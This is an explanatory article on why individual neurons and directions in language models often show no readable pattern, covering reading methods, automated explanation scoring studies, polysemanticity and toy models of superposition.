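# Why single neurons and directions in language models often show no readable pattern

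## What does it mean to read a neuron or a direction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Along the way it produces many intermediate numbers, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. A simple way to start is to pick one, such as the output of a single neuron, and look at which texts make it large and which predictions it makes more likely. Sometimes there is a clear pattern. For example, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic. Often, though, the researcher finds only passages or words with nothing visible in common.

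### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The transformer then looks up each token in an embedding table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers.

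At each token position, the model keeps a running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream, does its computation and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing. Its vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

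The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks, work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. The smallest GPT-2 has a stream of 768 entries and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, for a total of nearly 37,000 neurons.

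After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by an output matrix, or unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the stream vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

An MLP's neurons are its hidden units. The layer uses their activations to compute a vector that it adds to the residual stream, but the entries of that vector are not neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used these entries. Conclusions about them do not carry over to the hidden units.

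### What a neuron takes in and what it puts out

Write *x* for the stream vector at some token, after a rescaling step that models apply before each layer. A plain neuron has a vector of input weights *u* and a vector of output weights *v*, both as long as *x*. What it adds to the stream is

f(u · x) × v

where f is a simple curved function, the nonlinearity. The oldest common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. GELU and Swish are smooth approximations of it. The number f(u · x) is the neuron's activation.

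The input weights *u* determine which stream vectors activate the neuron. The output vector *v* is fixed after training, so the text affects only how much of it the neuron adds. The output of an MLP layer is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's current activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) base their whole analysis on this fact in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*.

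Most recent models use a gated neuron instead. Noam Shazeer introduced the variant named SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all took it up, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A SwiGLU neuron has a second set of reading weights, the gate *g*, and it adds

Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × v

to the stream, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The activation is now the product of two numbers, and either of them can be negative. Swish stays close to zero for negative inputs but dips slightly below it, to about −0.28 at the lowest. Some made-up inputs show the consequences:

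| Gate input g · x | Linear input u · x | Swish of the gate input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

A gated neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) illustrate a possible use of the gate in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. In their example, *g* detects that a verb is expected next, and *u* and *v* both correspond to the word "review". When a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing tendency toward or away from "review". Otherwise, it outputs almost nothing.

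Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of *u* and *v* together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation is therefore an accident of training and can only be interpreted together with *v*. Researchers call each sign a pole of the neuron, and the two poles may need separate descriptions.

### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as some set of activations. Its projection is its dot product with the current activation vector. Suppose a toy model's stream has three entries, currently (2, −1, 2). The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. Reading a direction means keeping only this number and ignoring everything else in the vector, so the quite different vector (0, 5, 3.5) gives the same reading of 2.8.

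Reading along the direction (0, 1, 0) gives the second entry, here −1. In the space of an MLP layer's activations, each neuron is a direction like this, along one coordinate axis, and every other direction mixes several neurons. The residual stream has no such special axes (no "privileged basis"), so researchers have to get directions there from somewhere else. Neurons provide some, because *u*, *g* and *v* are all directions in the stream, ignoring their lengths.

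### Two ways of taking a reading

The more common method looks at the reading side. A researcher runs the model over a corpus, a large body of text, and keeps the passages on which the chosen neuron reaches its highest values. These are its top-activating examples. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a paper on their tool for inspecting gated neurons, set out the procedure in detail:

1. They drew about 20 million tokens at random from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and cut every document off at 1,024 tokens. This left 45,734 texts.
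2. They ran OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, over all of them and recorded the activations of every neuron. The run took about five days on one graphics processor.
3. For each neuron, and for each of the four sign combinations in the table above, they kept the 16 texts with the most extreme values. A text counted once, however many high values it contained.
4. For a selection of neurons, a web page shows each of these texts up to two tokens past the one that set the neuron off, and a person looks for what the texts share.

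The steps are the same for a direction, except that the projection replaces the activation. Researchers now often use another language model for the last step, writing the label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this practice, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical labels. The person or model writing the label sees very little of the neuron's behaviour, since sixteen texts out of 45,734 are only about one in 2,900.

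Researchers use vocabulary projection to read the writing side of a neuron, and it needs no corpus. The researcher multiplies the output vector *v* by the output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then sorts the tokens by score. The tokens at the top of the list are the promoted tokens. In the toy model, let *v* be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and let the output matrix have the rows (1, 2, 1) for "tea", (0, 3, 0) for "the" and (−1, 1, −1) for "Monday". The scores are 1.4, 0 and −1.4, so "tea" comes first. If the neuron's activation is 2, it raises the logit of "tea" by 2.8, which makes "tea" about 16 times likelier relative to "the". If the activation is −2, "Monday" gets that boost instead, so the promoted tokens are at the bottom of the list when the activation is negative.

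Real lists can be just as tidy. Geva and colleagues found an output vector in GPT-2 whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another that favours "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein". They then sampled ten output vectors from each layer and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of each, counting only patterns that covered at least four tokens. In GPT-2, the students linked about 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Real output vectors are therefore clearly more readable than random ones, but people sometimes find themes in noise, so a reading means little unless it is compared with a baseline of random directions.

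The projection also treats *v* as though it went straight to the output, which is nearly true in a model with a single layer. In a deep model, later layers read the stream and add to it before the model applies the output matrix, and the list doesn't reflect what they add.

A neuron can seem incoherent when judged by the inputs that activate it but coherent when judged by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not indicate any link between the two. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron contributes the token "John". Its activation is negative, so it adds its output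 vector with the sign reversed.

### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers use the word "probing" for two activities that start from opposite ends.

In the older usage, researchers start with a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and test whether a layer carries information about it. They collect labeled sentences, record the layer's activation vector for each, and fit a classifier called a trained probe. The probe is usually linear, so fitting it amounts to finding a weight vector whose dot product with the activations is high for past-tense sentences and low for the rest. This weight vector, scaled to length one, is a direction. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences not used to fit it.

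In the looser usage, reading starts with picking a neuron or a direction. Someone then collects its top-activating examples or the tokens it promotes and tries to say what it means. They have no labels or accuracy figure, and the neuron or direction may have no meaning that they can state.

A trained probe can only test for concepts that somebody thought of in advance, which Feldhus and Kopf give as the motive for open-ended description. Inspection doesn't have this limit, but the unit inspected may not match any concept that people have a word for. Success with one method also doesn't imply success with the other. For example, a probe may detect the past tense almost perfectly even though the top-activating examples of its direction seem unrelated.

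### What counts as one thing

Behind both activities lies the idea of a feature, a property of the input that the model represents and uses. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, give the idea a mathematical form. They approximate an activation vector as a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength with which its feature is present:

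x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Here each *d* is a direction, each *f* is a strength that is zero for most inputs, and *b* is the constant. One feature they found this way is active almost exclusively on Arabic script. They take no position on whether models really consist of such features or the sum is merely a convenient description. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a single feature.

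A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

The problem with both definitions is that what counts as "one" thing depends on the observer. A neuron that responds to dogs, whales and bats has one job if the observer's list of concepts includes "mammal", and three if the list includes only species. In a family of image models, Cammarata found that a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. It would be odd to describe the small network's neuron as mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata therefore warns that the share of neurons with one job depends on what the observer accepts as "one thing"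 and on how weak an activation the observer considers. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation they serve, as the password cracker and the Gospel share the name "John".

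Some neurons are hard to describe this way. Bricken and colleagues studied a deliberately small model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English. That description is usable but coarse, and the neuron wouldn't help anyone detect Arabic, which makes up only a small part of what it responds to. Another neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A coarser description doesn't help here, because any category broad enough to include all four would include most of the corpus. Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns only that the text is probably one of these four kinds, and can't predict from them what else might activate it.

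Other neurons are readable in part. Gerstner and Schütze examined one in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds closely to the token "again". When its gate and linear inputs are both positive, they could find no pattern. The strongest example falls on the word "door" and the next strongest on the end of "volcanoes". When the gate is positive and the linear input is negative, which accounts for 67.7% of cases, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", a pattern with no obvious connection to "again". The examples fit "again" only when both inputs are negative, about 17% of the time. They occur where "again" is the right next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's full range runs from −5.12 to 3.48, so a tool that kept only the highest and lowest values would have missed them all.

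## How many neurons in language models have no readable pattern?

Published estimates of the share of neurons with no readable pattern range from none to most. Much of this variation comes from how much of a neuron's behaviour a description must cover for a rater to call the neuron readable.

### Patterns in every neuron

The oldest count, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, is also the most favourable. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and drew 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random, ten from each layer. They ran the model on every sentence in its training set, cut off after each word in turn, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing then read the 25 beginnings and wrote down every pattern that occurred in at least three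 of them.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. One first-layer neuron, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Shared topics were more common from layer 10 up, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows. A mechanical check on 1,600 neurons supported these labels, since deleting the last word of a neuron's top examples changed its activation less in upper layers than in lower ones.

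Three examples out of 25 is a low threshold. A neuron could meet it with several unrelated patterns and a fifth or more of its examples unexplained, and many researchers would call such a neuron polysemantic. But 3.6 patterns need not mean 3.6 separate functions, because patterns overlap. One neuron in layer 6 responded to military text and also to text ending in "base" or "bases", and the same sentences often fitted both descriptions. The researchers chose the threshold because they argued that three matches would be unlikely among random sentences. That is plausible, although readers have also found themes in the token lists of random vectors. The 2020 count is good evidence that a neuron's strongest examples usually have something in common, but it doesn't show whether anyone could use the patterns to predict what the neuron does on new text.

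### One explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, made prediction the test. Working at OpenAI, they covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and had GPT-4 do the reading. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

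1. Run GPT-2 XL over 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations, with the value beside each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation alone to a "simulator", also GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the score.

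The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and about 0 if the two have no linear relationship. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be active only on the token "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". On the text "from 2000 to 2001", its activations are 0, 10, 0 and 0, while the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.58. On "from 2000 to 2005", the activations and predictions are both 0, 10, 0 and 0, so the same wrong explanation scores 1.

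OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number of neurons with high-scoring explanations at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

The best figure for a typical neuron comes from Lee and colleagues, who repeated the procedure on 480 neurons, ten from each of the 48 layers. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and a GPT-3.5 model simulated the neurons' activations. The average score was a correlation of 0.12, which means the predictions account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Scores are also lower in deeper layers, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the work by Atkinson and Feucht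 (2024).

### What a low score can mean

An explanation may fail because the neuron has no simple pattern, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the test is a bad one. Lee and colleagues' experiment helps separate these causes. They kept the neurons fixed and changed only the prompt, replacing the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this change alone raised the average score by nearly a third, from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average was about 0.12 under either prompt. A better prompt and a stronger explainer both raised the score to about the same level, which suggests that something other than the explainer's reading ability was limiting the score by then.

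The scoring method could have caused the low scores. Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations themselves while looking at a display of each neuron's activations. For neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's original run, they gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5. Yet the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only 0.23 for neurons from the same pool. An explanation can evidently look right to a person and still predict token-by-token activations badly.

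Higher scores are possible, however. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, by alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10 these directions averaged 0.718, as Atkinson and Feucht report, while that layer's neurons averaged 0.147. A high average is expected because the search selects directions for their score, but it still means that GPT-4 could write and simulate good explanations when there was something easy to describe.

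Low scores may also come from the format, which allows only one short explanation per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives one unit in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles. A single sentence would miss most of that. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sorted each neuron's triggers into groups before explaining them, and their explanations correlated better with the real activations than explanations written in one pass. Some of the low scores from 2023 therefore belong to neurons with several describable patterns. Whether such a neuron counts as unreadable depends partly on the definition, since each part of its behaviour makes sense but the parts have no common theme.

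### What a high score can mean

The score can also overstate how well an explanation fits. Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each, they generated sentences containing things the explanation covered, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the items that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (its precision), and only 50% of the items that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (its recall). The F1 score, an average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations did carry information, but they were much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and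 the Declaration of Independence.

The made-up neuron for "2000" comes from their analysis of how this happens. The original score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never lowers the score. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a similar feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but this kind of scoring tends not to penalize it.

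Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, which is a strict standard. A neuron that responds strongly to colour words and faintly to a few other things would score lower because of the faint responses. Even so, within this top group the original score did not help identify the more accurate explanations, because its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

### Rating the whole range of activation

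Weak activations also matter a good deal for human ratings. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but polysemantic at weaker activations. In their one-layer model with 512 neurons, they divided the activation range of each neuron and learned feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Co-author Adam Jermyn then rated 162 neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. The rubric gave up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the promoted tokens, and 3 for how specific it was.

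The maximum score was 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The rater could not form even a hypothesis for at least half of the rated neurons, although the learned features did far better. An automated test gave a less extreme result in the same direction. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to distinguish the tokens the neuron promotes from random tokens. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

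This is the most discouraging result of the early counts, and it comes from one rater and a very small model. A score of zero also means only that the rater saw no pattern. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model may use a coherent concept that people have no natural way to describe, and OpenAI listed the same possibility among the limits of its explanations. A rater using the rubric can't distinguish such a neuron from one with no pattern at all.

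Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, carried out a similar exercise on a more recent model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. They drew 50 neurons at random from layer 13 and collected the ten texts that activated each one most, out of 200 million tokens of web text. One of the authors sorted them:

| Judgement | Neurons |
|---|---|
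| Surface pattern, such as a particular word or punctuation mark | 6 |
| Concept, such as a topic or sentiment | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 36 |

With a sample of 50, sampling error alone means the true share for the layer could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The annotator's standard is a more serious problem. The same person found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to try to get readable features. Either those features are nearly as hard to read as neurons, or the annotator was too strict.

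Ye's count and the 2020 count both relied on top examples alone, but their results differ sharply. Geva's students found no unreadable neurons among 160, and Ye's annotator found 36 among 50. The two studies used different models and also asked different questions. The students looked for anything that recurred three times in 25 texts, while the annotator judged whether the activations showed a clear pattern.

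Automated ratings are also hard to compare. Ye and colleagues also had a language model summarise each neuron and then make yes-or-no predictions of where it would be active. Gemma-2-2B's neurons scored 0.71 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.68 scored by the neurons of an untrained model with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, 0.75 against 0.66. *DUNE* (2026) scores the neurons in one layer of a small Gemma 3 model with four automated measures and obtains 63.4, 20.5, 71.7 and 2.0. The measures use different tasks, so a reader who saw only one score could form a very different view of the same neurons depending on which one it was.

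### Starting from the concept

These studies all started with a neuron and looked for its meaning. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead started with more than 100 features that people would recognise, such as the language of a passage or the part of speech of a word. They searched for neurons that detect these features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To do this, they used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only a fixed number of neurons. With a limit of one, the probe finds the neuron that best detects the feature.

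In the middle layers they found neurons that look dedicated to one kind of text. One is active on French, another on US patent documents. A neuron in the one-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. These neurons also appear to affect the models' predictions. In the smallest model, fixing the French neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest, where any one neuron has less influence, doing the same raised it by 0.2%.

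The early layers were different. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. For each one, they found many neurons whose activations distinguished the compound almost perfectly from its parts. On a broader corpus, however, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model, for example, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Someone looking only at the top 20 examples would have missed most of this variety. Yet when the researchers added up the activations of three such neurons, the total separated "social security" almost completely from everything else they observed.

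The search can't give the share of readable neurons because it finds only those that match concepts chosen in advance. A match can also overstate how well the concept describes the neuron. One neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 on the researchers' test data, but titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section headings, so the neuron was readable, but with a slightly different description. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that even the French neuron has a single meaning. It also responds to French names in other languages, and any random sample would miss a sufficiently rare second trigger.

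### Neurons that detect a word and ignore its sense

A neuron may look polysemantic because it responds to a single word that has different meanings. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and again in a sentence about a river. An automated measure that compares the two meanings will count them as two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how often a shared word explains why a neuron looks polysemantic.

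They took 407 English words with at least two distinct senses, from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared how similar the neuron activations were for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the sense, both or neither. In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of one word with different senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same sense. Their measure of the effect is a ratio:

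(same word, different sense − different word, same sense) ÷ (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

Each term is an average similarity. A ratio above zero means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a sense. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the later layers separate the senses better, but not fully.

Ait Hou and Hwa identified "form detectors", neurons that respond steadily to one word and much less to others. They counted a neuron as sense-blind if its average activations for the word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind, and only 0.1% responded much more strongly to one sense than to the other.

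That percentage is a share of form detectors, not of all polysemantic neurons, and the way form detectors are selected helps to produce it. A neuron that was strongly active for the financial "bank" and inactive for the river bank would not respond steadily to the word, so it would be less likely to qualify as a form detector. A more useful number for counting is the share of neurons flagged as polysemantic that were reclassified after correcting for word forms. It was 6.5% in layer 6 of GPT-2 and 10.4% when averaged over the layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors of each word. In the subset of inputs that contained words with several senses, they also found that about 57% of the input pairs behind a flag shared a word form.

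The problem is probably smaller for human ratings, because someone who reads the top examples of a "bank" neuron will see the word in every one and write it down. Geva's students would have recorded it as a shallow pattern, and Ye's annotator as a surface pattern. The problem mainly affects automated measures that compare meanings without checking the words.

### Larger and newer models

There is good evidence that a short explanation based on top examples rarely predicts what a neuron in GPT-2 XL does. OpenAI scored every neuron, and Lee and colleagues got the same low average with two different prompts. There is much less evidence that those neurons have no pattern at all. The two counts in which a human reader found no pattern in the typical neuron come from other models. One used the one-layer model with 512 neurons, where a single layer has to do all the processing that larger models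 spread over dozens of layers. The other used Gemma-2-2B, where the annotator had almost as much trouble interpreting sparse autoencoder features as neurons.

It is also unclear whether larger models have a higher or lower share of neurons with no readable pattern. OpenAI found that its method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. But it used the 2023 version of GPT-4 as the explainer throughout, and it also found that more capable explainers got higher scores. Gurnee and colleagues saw no single trend in the Pythia models. As models grew, some features gained a neuron of their own, others split into finer features over several neurons, and many hardly changed. They suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting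 on the internet. A probe for capitals would then do worse on the large model, even though that model's neurons were more specific.

Newer models also have gated neurons, which can take large positive or negative values. Ye and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when its value was above zero, so they never showed their annotator examples with negative values. For the neuron that contributes "John" through a negative activation, this procedure would have left out the examples that make sense. In 2026, several groups reported that most neurons become readable with better methods, while others disputed how widely this holds.

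## Why would a model give one neuron several jobs?

Researchers first saw neurons that seemed to do several jobs in image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues and a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, which showed a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains "mixed selectivity".

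A neuron with several jobs is called "polysemantic", whatever the cause. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share dimensions. But a neuron can also end up with several jobs in a model that has enough dimensions for every feature, so polysemanticity and superposition are different things, although people often use the words interchangeably.

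Why a model gives a neuron several jobs affects how much we can learn from the list of things that activate the neuron. If the model groups features that share some property, the list is a clue to that property, but if it groups them only because they rarely interfere with each other, we can learn almost nothing from the list about what the model has learned.

### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to show that superposition can happen at all. They trained networks small enough for them to check every weight. The input *x* is a list of made-up features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

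h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying *h* by Wᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with each column, so the network reads each feature by projecting *h* onto that feature's direction. The network then adds a constant, the bias *b*, to each reading. Training minimises the squared error between x′ and *x*, with each feature's error weighted by its "importance", which the researchers set.

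Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It gives the most important features directions at right angles to each other, one per dimension, and drops the rest. An additional feature could not be at right angles to all the others, and in a linear network the resulting interference always increases the loss by more than representing the feature reduces it.

With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, or how often a feature is zero. When features are always active, the network still drops the ones that don't fit. As they become rarer, it keeps more features than it has dimensions, beginning with the less important ones. The ReLU makes this possible by turning negative outputs into zero. When only one feature is active, any negative interference with the others is therefore harmless, and a slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

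### Five features in two dimensions

In one experiment, a network had to store five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature was active 5% of the time. After training, the five feature directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The dot product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart.

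The readings below follow from these two numbers. Each active feature has strength 1, and the bias is −0.31.

| Active features | Stage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dot product | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Dot product | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | After bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
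| 1 and 3 | Dot product | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias removes both false readings. It also lowers the true reading to 0.69, so the trained network compensates by making its directions slightly longer than one. The network can still read neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, correctly when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, it wrongly reads feature 2 as active and misses both 1 and 3.

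Such errors are rare if the features are rarely active. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two of them are active together on about one input in 1,000. Half of the pairs are neighbours, so a clash like the one between 1 and 3 happens about once in 2,000 inputs. If features are either 0 or 1, and the directions have their longer length, the pentagon has an average squared error of about 0.0013 per input. A network that kept two features and dropped three would have an error of about 0.03, more than 20 times as much. But if each feature is active half the time, the pentagon has an error of about 1.5, twice the 0.75 that results from dropping three features.

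Looking at one coordinate of *h* is like looking at one neuron. The coordinate responds to all five features, positively to some and negatively to others, unless a feature happens to be exactly perpendicular to that axis. The features have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

### The jump from dropping to sharing

The simplest case has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Setting W to (1, 0) keeps the first feature and drops the second, while (1, −1) keeps both by giving them opposite directions. With (1, −1), the network recovers either feature correctly when it is active alone, but when both are active they cancel and the network recovers neither.

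Suppose again that each of the two features is 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, and that they are equally important. Dropping one gives an average squared error of p(1 − p), while sharing gives 2p². Sharing therefore gives a smaller error when p is below one third. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to about 8%.

At the threshold, the best W jumps from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water. They found it both in their formulas and in trained networks, ten for each combination of sparsity and importance. In larger networks, the opposite pair worked so well that it remained the preferred arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. If such a pair lay along a neuron's axis, a researcher would see the neuron do one job when its value was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative.

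If superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real models, the features that share a neuron should be rare and seldom occur in the same text, but they need not have anything else in common. Later layers should also be able to recover each feature by combining several neurons, as the toy network does with Wᵀ. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found fit this description quite well, because adding them together isolates the phrase, though no single one of them does.

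However, the toy network was designed to have fewer dimensions than features, and to have features that are independent of each other. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Causes that need no shortage

Neurons can mix features even when a model has enough dimensions for every feature. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but the first neuron still responds to both, with 0.8 for one and −0.6 for the other. Projecting onto (0.8, 0.6) recovers the first feature alone, so the mixing comes entirely from measuring along the neuron's axis. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure for features to align with neurons. This pressure is weak for rare features because two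 of them seldom pass through the nonlinearity at the same time.

The computation itself may also call for a mixture. A network that needs to multiply two quantities x and y can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and let some neurons approximate the first square and others the second. A neuron in the first group is active when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher who varies one quantity at a time would conclude that it has two jobs. There are only two quantities here, so nothing is in short supply, and one could equally well say that the neuron has the single job of tracking x + y.

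Chance may also give one neuron several jobs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues on this effect in simplified networks with at least as many neurons as features. Training starts from random weights, so two features may happen to start closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep them there even though other neurons are free. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would still share a neuron. The survey reports that Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models, but this doesn't show that chance accounts for much of the mixing in a large language model.

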